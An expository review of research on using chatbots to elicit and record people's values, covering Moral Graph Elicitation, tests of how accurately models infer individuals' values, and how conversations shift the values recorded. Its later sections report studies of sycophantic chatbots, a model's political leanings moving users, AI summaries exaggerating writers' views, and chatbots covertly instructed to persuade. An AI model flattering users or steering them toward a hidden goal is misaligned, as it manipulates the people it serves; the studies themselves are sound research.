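Suppose the town has three cards for the context of keeping records about people. The home worker's is "Being Left Alone" and the carer's is "Guarding Confidences". A third resident's card, "Answerable Oversight", is about whether people can see and challenge what the council has recorded about them. Thirty residents read a story that moves from the first card to the second, and 24 think the narrator became wiser. Twelve others read a story that moves from the second to the third, and 8 think the same of its narrator. Nobody compares the first card with the third. The graph has two links because most readers of each story thought the narrator became wiser.

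| Value | Direct votes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Left Alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guarding Confidences | 24 | 1 + 0.85 × 1 | 1.85 |
| Answerable Oversight | 8 | 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 | 2.57 |

By direct votes, "Guarding Confidences" wins easily. PageRank puts "Answerable Oversight" first, because the value that links to it has support of its own. Without the link between the first two cards, "Answerable Oversight" would have scored only 1.85. It gains the other 0.72 from residents who never saw it. (Software usually rescales the scores to add up to 1, which doesn't change the order.)

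Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to recruiting for an unusual job. You ask each person to name the best person they know and then follow the referrals, rather than asking everyone to vote for a candidate. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which sets out the original design, makes the same argument with three people. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Since Alice considers Betty wise on this subject, it may be fair to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too.

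The argument is reasonable, but Alice has endorsed only Betty's value, and she may not trust Betty's opinion of other people's values. In the trial, people could also compare the second and third cards without holding either value, so the voter in Betty's place might know no more than Alice. The 24 residents in the example might well reject "Answerable Oversight" if they saw it. The researchers acknowledge that they assume judgments carry over from one link to the next. They think this holds for one step and call for more research on longer chains.

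The researchers hope that people with relevant experience will have more influence without anyone appointing them as experts. To test this, they searched the abortion interviews for participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. In the 60 conversations they found, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22%, or about 13. As the researchers added more participants' votes to the graph, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly when ranked by direct votes. The paper's abstract says that the process "often" brings expert values to the top, which is a broad claim to base on one value and one question.

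### The trial with 500 Americans

The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes. The chatbot helped 97% of them produce a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

In a survey at the end, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 70.3% had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also showed people their own value in the graph, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said its position was fair. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe the same 89% as endorsing the wiser value over their own, which is a stronger claim than the question they report asking about fairness can support.

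The method also seems to have worked for people who began with slogans. A language model rated how ideological each person's first message was, and this rating did not correlate with how well people thought the final values expressed what they cared about. According to the institute's first report, Republicans endorsed their values more strongly than Democrats did, while Democrats gained more respect for others.

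For comparison, the researchers ran two deliberations on the voting platform Polis, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. Both were modelled on Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic researchers in which members of the public used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The most widely supported rules became a "constitution", a list of principles that guides the training of a language model. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that such rules are often too vague to guide a model, and give "The AI should be fun" as an example. A values card at least specifies what the model should attend to, and each link specifies the context in which it applies.

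The first Polis deliberation repeated Anthropic's question and its first 25 statements. The second asked how ChatGPT should answer the girl considering an abortion, and started from the first 25 opening messages participants sent in the interviews. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher than Polis on every survey question compared.

The result favors the interviews but is hard to interpret because the two methods differ in almost every way. One group talked about themselves with an attentive chatbot and then read cards and stories that GPT-4 had written, while the other group voted on short comments. In the second deliberation, those comments were people's raw first reactions, which the interview is meant to replace. Participants may have gained respect for each other because they learned what others cared about, or because GPT-4 phrased it agreeably. The institute acknowledges in its original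 design that the wording of the cards makes it easier for people of different ideologies to embrace the same one. Researchers could separate these explanations by letting Polis users vote on finished values cards.

According to the first report, the figure for respect comes from asking people whether they had gained respect for other participants on seeing their values, but the report's summary describes this as respect for "those across the political divide". Nobody rated the other party before and after taking part, so the trial did not measure affective polarization.

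The stakes were also low. Lazar and Manuali argue that projects of this kind ask people, like jurors, to discuss problems that mostly don't concern them directly, and that almost any method would look attractive in those conditions. The institute partly agrees, noting that participants were judging a process and had never used a model trained on the graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

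### Are conflicts between values illusory?

Participants from across the political spectrum produced a graph on abortion, parenting and the Capitol riot that was almost free of contradictions. Klingefjord and colleagues explain this mainly by arguing that many conflicts between values are illusory. Two people may defend opposing slogans but hold compatible values, or their values may suit different contexts. When two values do conflict, there is often a third that balances them and that both sides consider wiser. The researchers left a conflict out of the graph if it could not be resolved in any of these ways, which they say happened about 4% of the time. The rate was similar in the first report, where 2 of 71 candidate links were dropped because people disagreed about their direction.

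Some evidence supports this. The institute searched its data for cases where a Republican had chosen one value, a Democrat had chosen another, and both had judged a third value wiser than their own. It reports finding many, but does not say how many or how often the search failed.

But the 4% figure does not measure how often values conflict. Eighty-five cards make 3,570 possible pairs, and the graph links only 100 of them, less than 3%. GPT-4 chose which pairs to turn into stories, picking those that looked like better and worse versions of the same thing. Two values that are simply opposed would be unlikely to get a story, so they would not show up as a conflict.

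The definition of a value removes other conflicts before the comparison starts. The original design discusses people who arrive with "bad values" such as white supremacy. The institute's definition excludes these, and the chatbot should look for a relatable motive behind them, such as protecting one's community. A white supremacist and a civil rights activist might both accept a card about protecting their community, but they would still disagree about who belongs to it.

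Some of the agreement also comes from asking a more general question. The institute accepts that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but finds that they agree much more when asked what it should take into account. This can be useful, though people may also be agreeing because the answers are vague. One of the paper's tests raises the same doubt. Participants saw cards from all three questions and picked those that would be wise to apply to their own question. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations, but it could equally mean that many of the cards are general enough to sound wise anywhere.

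The abortion question shows how little the graph may reveal about policy. The card "Religious Adherence" ended up in a branch whose winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. The woman who spoke of murder and a supporter of abortion rights could both endorse this as advice for a chatbot and still vote for opposite abortion laws. The institute reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed on values for ChatGPT despite their different views on abortion.

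Neither the paper nor the first report includes a measure of people's policy positions before and after the process, and the survey came only at the end. The trial therefore provides no evidence about whether individual positions moved or the partisan gap narrowed. It also asked what an AI should consider when advising someone else, so the cards may not contain the values people would vote by. For example, someone who firmly opposes abortion might still want a chatbot to be gentle and neutral with a frightened girl.

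Moral Graph Elicitation was designed for questions that have a wise answer to be found by combining what many people know. It is not meant for deciding which group wins and which loses, and its stages deliberately filter out group interests. Where participants disagree, the graph contains no recommendation, and the response is left to the model's discretion. If the links form a loop, so that each value in it is judged wiser than the last, the researchers suggest giving people separate models or falling back on a vote. They found one small loop in the trial and ignored its links.

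Leaving conflicts out is more acceptable for a chatbot, which can describe both sides of an unresolved question, than for a town, whose council has to either install the cameras or not. Even if both camps agree that "Answerable Oversight" is the wisest value, one might think an appeals panel satisfies it while the other thinks no log of number plates ever could. Lazar and Manuali argue that language models are the wrong tool for reconciling competing values and interests, because the losing side needs a procedure that is simple, transparent and open to challenge. A moral graph meets part of this demand, since anyone can trace a winning value back to the votes and interviews behind it. But language models wrote the cards and the stories, merged the cards and selected the pairs, and a losing side would find those steps much harder to check than a show of hands.

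### Work since the trial

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) uses Moral Graph Elicitation as its main case study but adds no new trial. It argues more broadly for what it calls thick models of value, which represent values with some account of what a value is and when one improves on another. Preferences and plain-text lists of principles lack this structure. The paper also suggests applications well beyond chatbots, such as AI agents that use moral graphs to represent citizens in negotiations that move too fast for the public to follow.

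That goes far beyond a study of 500 people and three questions. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and lists whether the method can work for larger and more diverse populations as an open question. It also reports that 89% of participants found both the process and its output fair, but the original question was only about the position of each person's own value.

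The plan to train a model on a graph has produced less evidence than its creators hoped. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an openly available model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months, but the project's final report contains no results and refers readers to the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter. The institute later released a small model, described in its *WiseLLama-8B*. That model was trained on artificially generated conversations about values, so it cannot show how people would react to a model that follows a graph they built themselves. The original run still appears to be the only published trial of the full method with human participants.

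## How accurately chatbots record a person's values

In the moral graph trial, the main evidence that a values card was accurate was the participant's approval, but approval alone is a doubtful test. Researchers also compare records with questionnaires, repeat the measurement, and try to predict what people will do. All of these checks assume that the person's values stay the same throughout, but *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 adults, found that a brief conversation with a chatbot can temporarily shift them.

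### Four tests of accuracy

Suppose a chatbot interviews the home carer about the cameras and records that being dependable to her patients matters more to her than order in the streets. The town could check this against a validated questionnaire, which psychologists have tested on many people to see whether it measures what it should. But a questionnaire also has errors, and its questions are usually about life in general. In the East Asian study by Yao and colleagues, such a questionnaire was barely better than a coin toss at predicting which value a person would put first in a concrete situation.

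The town could also show the carer the record and ask whether it is right, because she knows things about herself that no questionnaire covers. But she may accept a well-written description that she would never have given on her own.

Another check is to interview the person again two weeks later, or to have the model read the same transcript twice. If the record comes out differently each time, it is unreliable. But a stable record can still be wrong, because a model may consistently overstate how much everyone values independence.

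Finally, the town could use the record of her values to predict a later choice, such as whether she will support an amendment requiring the camera records to be deleted within an hour. Flattering her doesn't make the prediction more accurate. But choices also depend on money, habit and party, so the prediction may be wrong even if the record is accurate, and a model with no information about her values may guess correctly from her job.

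### Schwartz's 19 values

Researchers who compare a chatbot's record of a person's values with a questionnaire often use Schwartz's. His original theory had ten values. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes the refined version, which has 19 and is based on a survey of 6,059 people in ten countries. It splits some of the original values into two or more, such as security into personal security and societal security.

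The 19 values form a circle in which adjacent values have similar motives and opposite values conflict. The circle has four broad regions. Openness to change includes self-direction and stimulation, and is opposite conservation, which includes security, tradition and conformity. Self-enhancement includes achievement and power, and is opposite self-transcendence, which includes caring for people close to you and concern for everyone else.

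The questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value, such as "It is important to them to care for nature". Respondents rate each from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), and the average of the three ratings is the raw score for that value. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers subtract the person's average over all 57 items from each raw score, as Yun, Su and Wang explain in *AI and My Values* (2026). Someone who scores 5 on societal security and averages 4.5 overall gets +0.5. Someone who scores 4 but averages 3 gets +1, because security stands out more among that person's values.

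### Right on average, wrong about the person

A record can match a group's average values and still reverse individuals' priorities. For example, a resident who supports the cameras and the home worker who opposes them could each have two values rated from 1 to 6.

| | Supporter: security | Supporter: self-direction | Home worker: security | Home worker: self-direction | Average: security | Average: self-direction |
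|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Uniform record | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Swapped record | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Both records reproduce the averages exactly. The uniform record gives everyone the same profile, which happens to put the home worker's priorities in the right order but reverses the supporter's. The swapped record has the right amount of variety but is wrong about both people. A council that only wanted the town's average could use either record, but neither would help it work out who might accept an amended law.

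Counting near misses as correct can also hide errors in the order of a person's values. If someone rates security 5 and self-direction 4, a chatbot that records 4 and 5 is within one point on both values but reverses their order.

### A month of chat with "Day"

Yun and colleagues tested whether a language model can work out people's values from small talk, using a method they call the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). They recruited 20 people through personal and professional networks. The participants averaged 23 years old and came from 15 cultural backgrounds. For about a month, they texted with Day, a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers prompted Day to chat like a good friend, and the prompt did not mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours chatting.

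Participants filled in the 57-item questionnaire themselves. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same questionnaire on their behalf, giving a reason for every rating. In a two-hour interview, participants explored a map of the topics they had discussed, rated answers the model had written in their voice, and compared charts of their values.

The model gave the same rating as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. For whole values, the rank correlation between the model's and participants' ratings was about 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Yun and colleagues call this moderate agreement. The 63.6% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a random guess on a six-point scale lands within one point between a third and a half of the time. Someone who always guessed 5 would be within one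 point whenever the true answer was 4, 5 or 6.

Results varied widely between values. In the table, weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, counting larger disagreements more heavily. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
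| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Conformity to rules | 14.3% | 57.1% | 0.12 |
| Power through wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Societal security | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Self-direction of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For self-direction of thought, the model's rating was within one point of the participant's own three-quarters of the time, but its ratings barely distinguished participants who valued it more from those who valued it less. Most participants probably rated it highly and the model did too, much like the uniform record described above. The questionnaire may also be partly responsible, because participants' own answers to its three items on this value had an internal consistency of only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect.

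Overall, the model overstated self-direction and understated tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that its training data biased it toward openness. But the chats may explain part of the error. Only 6% of the topics that the software extracted from them concerned culture, and the model sometimes gave a value a low score because the participant hadn't mentioned it. One participant gave a 5 to the importance of a secure and stable country, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never talked about it. Another gave wealth a 5, but the model gave it a 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. A chatbot that asked directly about tradition and security could avoid errors caused by missing information, but it would not remove any bias from training.

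By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Seven thought that it can have them.

### Why approval is weak evidence

The 13 convinced participants agreed with a general statement about AI, which is weak evidence that the model was right about them. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred a chart based on their questionnaire to one based on the model's answers.

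Some participants changed their minds about themselves after reading the model's reasons. The man who had rated national security 5 read the model's explanation for its rating of 2 and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself. But the model's only evidence was that the subject had not come up, and he may have deferred to the explanation because it was fluently written. Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output over their own judgment.

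Descriptions of values are also easy to accept because most values sound good. Participants rated four unlabelled answers to questions they had written themselves, again on a scale from 1 to 6. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, those based on their questionnaires 4.62, and those based on randomly chosen values 3.70, slightly above the midpoint. Only answers written to reflect the opposite of the person's values fell below the midpoint, averaging 2.27. One participant gave a 6 to both the answer meant to match his values and the one meant to oppose them, because he didn't find them contradictory.

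Deferring to the model can be reasonable, because questionnaire answers are sometimes inaccurate. Two participants realised that they had misread questionnaire items, and a Korean participant said she had followed a national habit of choosing answers near the middle. When a questionnaire and a chatbot disagree, the chatbot may therefore be right, but a person's approval after reading a persuasive explanation doesn't show that it is.

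A more demanding test would ask people to pick out their own record from several before seeing any explanation. The other records should come from people with similar opinions, since almost anyone can rule out a record of opposite views. The carer, for example, should be able to tell her values card from the home worker's. The high approval rates for values cards in the moral graph trial do not show that participants could have identified their own cards in this way.

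### Models built from two-hour interviews

People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, which limits how well any record can predict their answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured this limit with 1,052 American adults. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life and their views on society. They then answered surveys and played economic games for real money, and did both again two weeks later. In a later revision of the study, the researchers gave each transcript to Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer as that person.

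The table covers 150 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The last column divides each accuracy figure by how consistently people answered the same questions two weeks apart.

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
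| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An earlier version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the models replicated people's answers "85% as accurately" as the people themselves did. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is not a raw rate of agreement. By that standard, giving everyone the most common answer, which requires no information about the individual, would score 75% in the new version.

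Still, the interviews made predictions nine points more accurate than demographics did, closing almost half the gap between the demographic predictions and how consistently people gave the same answers themselves. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of the interview, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. But most of these questions are not about values, and for about one in ten the transcript already contained the answer. The results are therefore only indirect evidence that a chatbot could write an accurate record of someone's values.

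The economic games come closer to testing whether a record predicts later choices. Players decided how much money to share with someone else or put into a common pool. Giving the model a two-hour life-story interview and survey answers did not help it predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys, 0.27 with only the person's demographics, and 0.28 when the average choice was predicted for everyone. When people played again two weeks later, their own choices differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

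Models trained on other players' choices had a smaller error (0.24), but they achieved it by giving nearly everyone the same answer. If a town judged records of its residents' values by average error alone, it might choose one that doesn't show how residents differ.

The models also made people look more ideologically consistent than they are. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the models based on demographics, and 0.38 in the models given interviews and surveys. If the town used such models in place of residents, it would probably overestimate how closely their opinions follow party lines.

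### Reading values in text

Judging a chatbot's record is harder because people disagree about which values a text expresses. Epstein and colleagues recruited 1,079 Americans, taught them Schwartz's 19 values, and turned away those who failed a short test. Each participant then rated how strongly 30 posts from X expressed each value. For the post "Not all disabilities are visible!", raters agreed that it expressed concern for equality and not tradition, but disagreed about humility.

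The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of a post was only 0.20, and between a person's ratings and GPT-4o's it was 0.17. Training the model on posts that people had rated similarly raised its correlation with people to 0.29. Adjusting its predictions to each rater, using 25 sample ratings, raised it to 0.33, so people agreed with the adjusted model more than with each other.

These correlations exaggerate the disagreement. Many posts express few values, and if two raters each see a trace of a single, different value in a post, their ratings have a slightly negative correlation even though they agree on the other 17 values. But some of the disagreement is real. For eight of the values, how strongly raters held the value predicted whether they saw it in the posts, which suggests that they were projecting. Checking a chatbot's record against a single human reader therefore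 partly measures that reader's values. A chatbot that interviews people can at least ask them what they meant.

Transcripts of deliberation add another difficulty, because someone must also work out which values conflict and which speakers agree. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, Singh (2026) tested three small language models on six invented discussions of public safety. Two human coders separately listed the values, tensions and points of consensus, then agreed on an answer key. Singh scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's items that were correct with the share of the answer key's items that it found, and has a maximum of 1.

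The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.58 and the worst 0.40. The two coders' original lists scored 0.50 against each other. The best model did not necessarily outperform the coders, because the coders discussed their differences before settling the key.

When Singh developed the prompts, using a different small model and five debates from the UK House of Commons, the model did worst at identifying value tensions. In the last round, about 91% of the values it listed were correct, though it found only 31% of the values in the answer key. Only one in eight of the tensions it listed was correct. During development, models often mistook one speaker weighing two options for a conflict between speakers. In the town, such a model might notice that people had mentioned privacy and safety but misidentify who disagreed about them.

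Singh also had a larger language model grade the results. It gave every combination of model and prompt more than 4.5 out of 5, and its ranking of them was almost unrelated to their F1 scores. Another AI's approval therefore can't replace checking a record against the transcript. Singh tested models far smaller than today's best, which may score much higher. But better models would not resolve the coders' disagreements about what counts as a value or a tension.

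### Do value differences predict disagreement?

If records of people's values capture what divides them, they should help predict who disagrees with whom. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, using 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 Reddit users. They trained a language model to detect Schwartz's original ten values in a comment and built each user's profile from how often each value came up. They then took pairs of posts from forums on Brexit, climate, Black Lives Matter, the Democrats and the Republicans. Human annotators had labelled each pair as agreeing or disagreeing. If values drive disagreement, users who disagreed should have had less similar profiles than those who agreed.

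The researchers ran 100 tests of whether users with similar values agreed more, varying the forum, the measure of similarity and the minimum amount of data per user. Most tests favoured no link. Six favoured a link, five of them in the Black Lives Matter forum, where users' profiles were the most diverse. The researchers also asked 26 people to fill in a values questionnaire and judge posts, but the results from these 572 judgments were mostly inconclusive.

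Values may still have a lot to do with disagreement. The model's training data combined comments for and against a value, so a user who mocks tradition and one who defends it could end up with the same profile. Some users had also written little that involved values, and others disagreed about facts or details. In a later summary, *Value-Sensitive Disagreement Analysis for Online Deliberation*, van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues suggest that differences between profiles can still indicate that people have diverse motivations. But a town could not use profiles like these to predict which residents will disagree about the cameras, so it would have to ask them directly.

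### Whose values are misread?

There is little direct evidence about whose values chatbots misread most often. Park and colleagues compared how accurately their models predicted the survey answers of different groups. When the models used only interviews, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups. Adding survey answers reduced this gap to 5.2 points, the same as the gap between groups in how consistently people answered. Accuracy differed by 1.8 to 3.6 points across racial groups and hardly at all by gender. Compared with models that used only demographics, those that used both interviews and surveys had a smaller gap between education groups (2.7 points, down from 6.9) but a larger one between religious attendance groups (3.9 points, up from 2.7).

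Chatbots may be particularly likely to misrepresent people with traditional values. The model in the VAPT study understated tradition even though, as Yun and colleagues acknowledge, the study's young participants probably included few of the people who care about it most. The same error could distort the record much more for an older, more religious group. Epstein and colleagues found that adjusting their model to individual raters helped Republicans and men more than others, which suggests that the unadjusted model had reflected these groups' reading of the posts less well.

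A model is more likely to misrecord the values of people who say little, whatever their politics, because it has less to go on and may treat their silence as indifference. People on the right were more likely to suspect the German voting chatbot of bias. If that suspicion makes them say less about the values that models already tend to understate, the record of their values could be even less accurate.

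## How the conversation can change the values it is meant to record

Suppose the carer starts her interview thinking mainly about her patients. The chatbot asks how the fines would affect her working day and how much freedom she has to plan her route. These are reasonable questions, but in a questionnaire afterwards she may rate her independence as more important than she would have before the interview. The record would match what she now says, but the town would wrongly assume that she already held that view when the interview began.

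A conversation can influence someone in several ways, and each requires a different comparison group.

| Source of influence | What a participant might see | Comparison that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The considerations the chatbot raises | Even-handed questions that dwell on one side of the issue | People who read a fixed list of considerations, or think alone for the same time |
| The model's own leanings | Nothing unusual, or better arguments on one side | People who state their views without a chatbot |
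| Flattery and agreement | Praise, and reasons for what they already think | A neutral chatbot with the same tone, and a group with no chatbot |
| The wording of the summary | A fluent text that is firmer than what they said | The person's own text, rated by readers who don't know which is which |
| Deliberate persuasion | A helpful assistant that doesn't mention its goal | A chatbot with the same facts and no goal |

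### Three chatbots with neutral instructions

*Deflecting the Value Compass* reports a preregistered experiment in which 200 American adults wrote advice on three dilemmas posted on Reddit. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a disabled sibling had signed a lease on a flat two hours away. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants rated 19 descriptions from Schwartz's questionnaire, one for each value. The descriptions were different each time.

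The study used AI only in the second round, when 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. All three chatbots had the same instructions: to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma on the same screen.

The researchers calculated a personal focus score by subtracting people's average rating for conservation and self-transcendence from their average for openness to change and self-enhancement. At first every group scored below zero, which means they put more weight on social values. After the conversations, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, compared with the fixed text. These are small to medium effects (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the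 shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement (achievement and power), and people did not report caring much less about others.

The shift had largely disappeared by the next task, which used a new dilemma and no AI. The three groups were then within 0.1 points of the fixed-text group, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The typical session lasted 29 minutes, so the shift faded within minutes.

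The fixed-text group also read AI-written text and answered the same questionnaires, so neither can explain the difference. But the conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading and required writing. The chatbots could also bring up new considerations, while the fixed text only restated those in the dilemma. So the experiment can't separate the effect of the considerations the chatbots chose from the effect of thinking longer about someone's problem. The researchers suspect that the models passed on the individualism of the Western societies that shaped them. That is plausible, but people who talked to a person, or wrote alone for the same time, might have shifted in the same way.

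By the third round, people's values had also become less spread out relative to those of the fixed-text group. People differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others, but their priorities did not become more alike. About half of the gap between the groups arose because the fixed-text group's values had become more spread out. Anyone who measured only the spread could easily have reported that the chatbots had reduced disagreement about values.

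### The model's own leanings

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to place their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). A comparison group recorded a short statement of their own views without AI. The rest talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The model had no assigned position in some conversations, and in others it was instructed to maintain one of the two sides, though not to persuade.

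Compared with people who only recorded their views, those who talked to the model with no assigned position moved 0.37 points toward the view that feminism has not gone far enough. People moved 0.96 points toward that view when the model defended it, but only 0.38 points toward the view that feminism has gone too far when the model defended that one. When the model argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of 24.5% of those who disagreed, compared with 82.7% when it argued the other side.

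This looks like a leaning in the model, though good arguments for one side may have been easier to find, or people may have felt pressure to sound progressive. The study covers one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Still, a town cannot assume that a chatbot told to stay neutral will have no influence. In 73% of the conversations where the model had no assigned position, it introduced facts or examples the participant had not mentioned. Forbidding a chatbot interviewer to do this would be a sensible precaution, but the chatbot would still choose what to ask about.

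Using several models would help only if their leanings differed enough to cancel out. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's values in nearly the same direction, so averaging their results would not have removed the shift. Comparing models could still reveal that one of them is unusual, or that an update has changed it. *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) points out that outsiders know little about how AI companies configure their assistants or how often they change them. A town that interviews residents in spring and again in autumn should at least check that it is using the same version.

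### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when agreement isn't warranted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An agreeable chatbot interviewer might make the home worker more opposed to the cameras and the cameras' supporters more enthusiastic.

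A chatbot can change people's values during the conversation if it flatters them strongly. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. But the researchers had made these chatbots especially agreeable or disagreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect in the same experiments.

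Conlon and Schwardmann ran a broader test with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decisions, including investments, sharing money and support for public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either consulted a chatbot or went straight to their decision. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to bring up an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% expected them to move apart. A more sycophantic version brought people together less, but did not leave them further apart than having no chat.

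People probably learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. They converged more when it offered a larger share of opposing arguments and more facts. An interviewer that supplies neither facts nor arguments is less able to make people's views more extreme, but it also can't provide the information that seems to have offset the flattery here. We therefore can't tell from the results on advice chatbots how much a flattering interviewer would affect people's views.

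Frantzi and colleagues also found no link between sycophancy and opinion change. But the model was sycophantic in 98% of the conversations where it had no assigned position and 87% of those where it had one, so they had few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. People did feel more agreement with the model when it flattered them.

The best comparison for a sycophantic chatbot is a neutral one with the same tone, ideally alongside one that challenges people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares all three, with identical style instructions for each. A town can't rely on residents to report sycophancy, because participants in the political experiments thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. People do notice uncritical agreement when researchers exaggerate it, as in *The Social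 Sycophancy Scale* (2026).

### Words that people accept as their own

Concern about AI wording began with writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports similar results from two experiments with 2,582 people. Their topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

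Those assistants were deliberately biased. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary assistants, and its results bear directly on whether people will correct a summary of their values. In the main study, 1,501 people in Britain rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then used the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write a new paragraph, which the participant could edit until it reflected their opinion.

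Writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. But when readers who didn't know AI was involved read the AI versions, they thought the writers were more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (7.8) and less angry (3.7). If the carer had said she was a bit worried that someone could work out who was ill, the AI's summary might be that patient confidentiality must come first. She would probably approve it, and the council would then think she was less open to compromise than she is.

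Letting people edit the summary is therefore a weak safeguard. Warning them that AI tends to make their opinions sound more extreme did not lead them to edit more, and telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly help either. The added extremity fell from 7.4 to 3.4 points when the model wrote several versions and software trained on readers' ratings picked the one closest to the writer's own position. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's text also fell, from 59% to 49%.

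The distortion was roughly half as large when the model started from a full paragraph instead of a rating or bullet points. A town could therefore let residents explain their views at length before the chatbot summarises them, and print a few of their own sentences on each card. The wording can also sway the people who read the cards. The AI-assisted paragraphs persuaded readers more than the human ones did, but only when the AI had substantially changed how the writer came across.

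### Chatbots with a hidden goal

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, studied how a chatbot that takes a side affects people's views. They had 336 Americans rate their support for defence spending from 1 (cut substantially) to 8 (increase substantially), before and after at least six exchanges with a chatbot. A neutral chatbot asked balanced questions. A second was instructed to persuade people to support cutting spending, and a third to persuade them to support increasing it. The two persuasive chatbots were told to appeal to fiscal conservatism without mentioning it.

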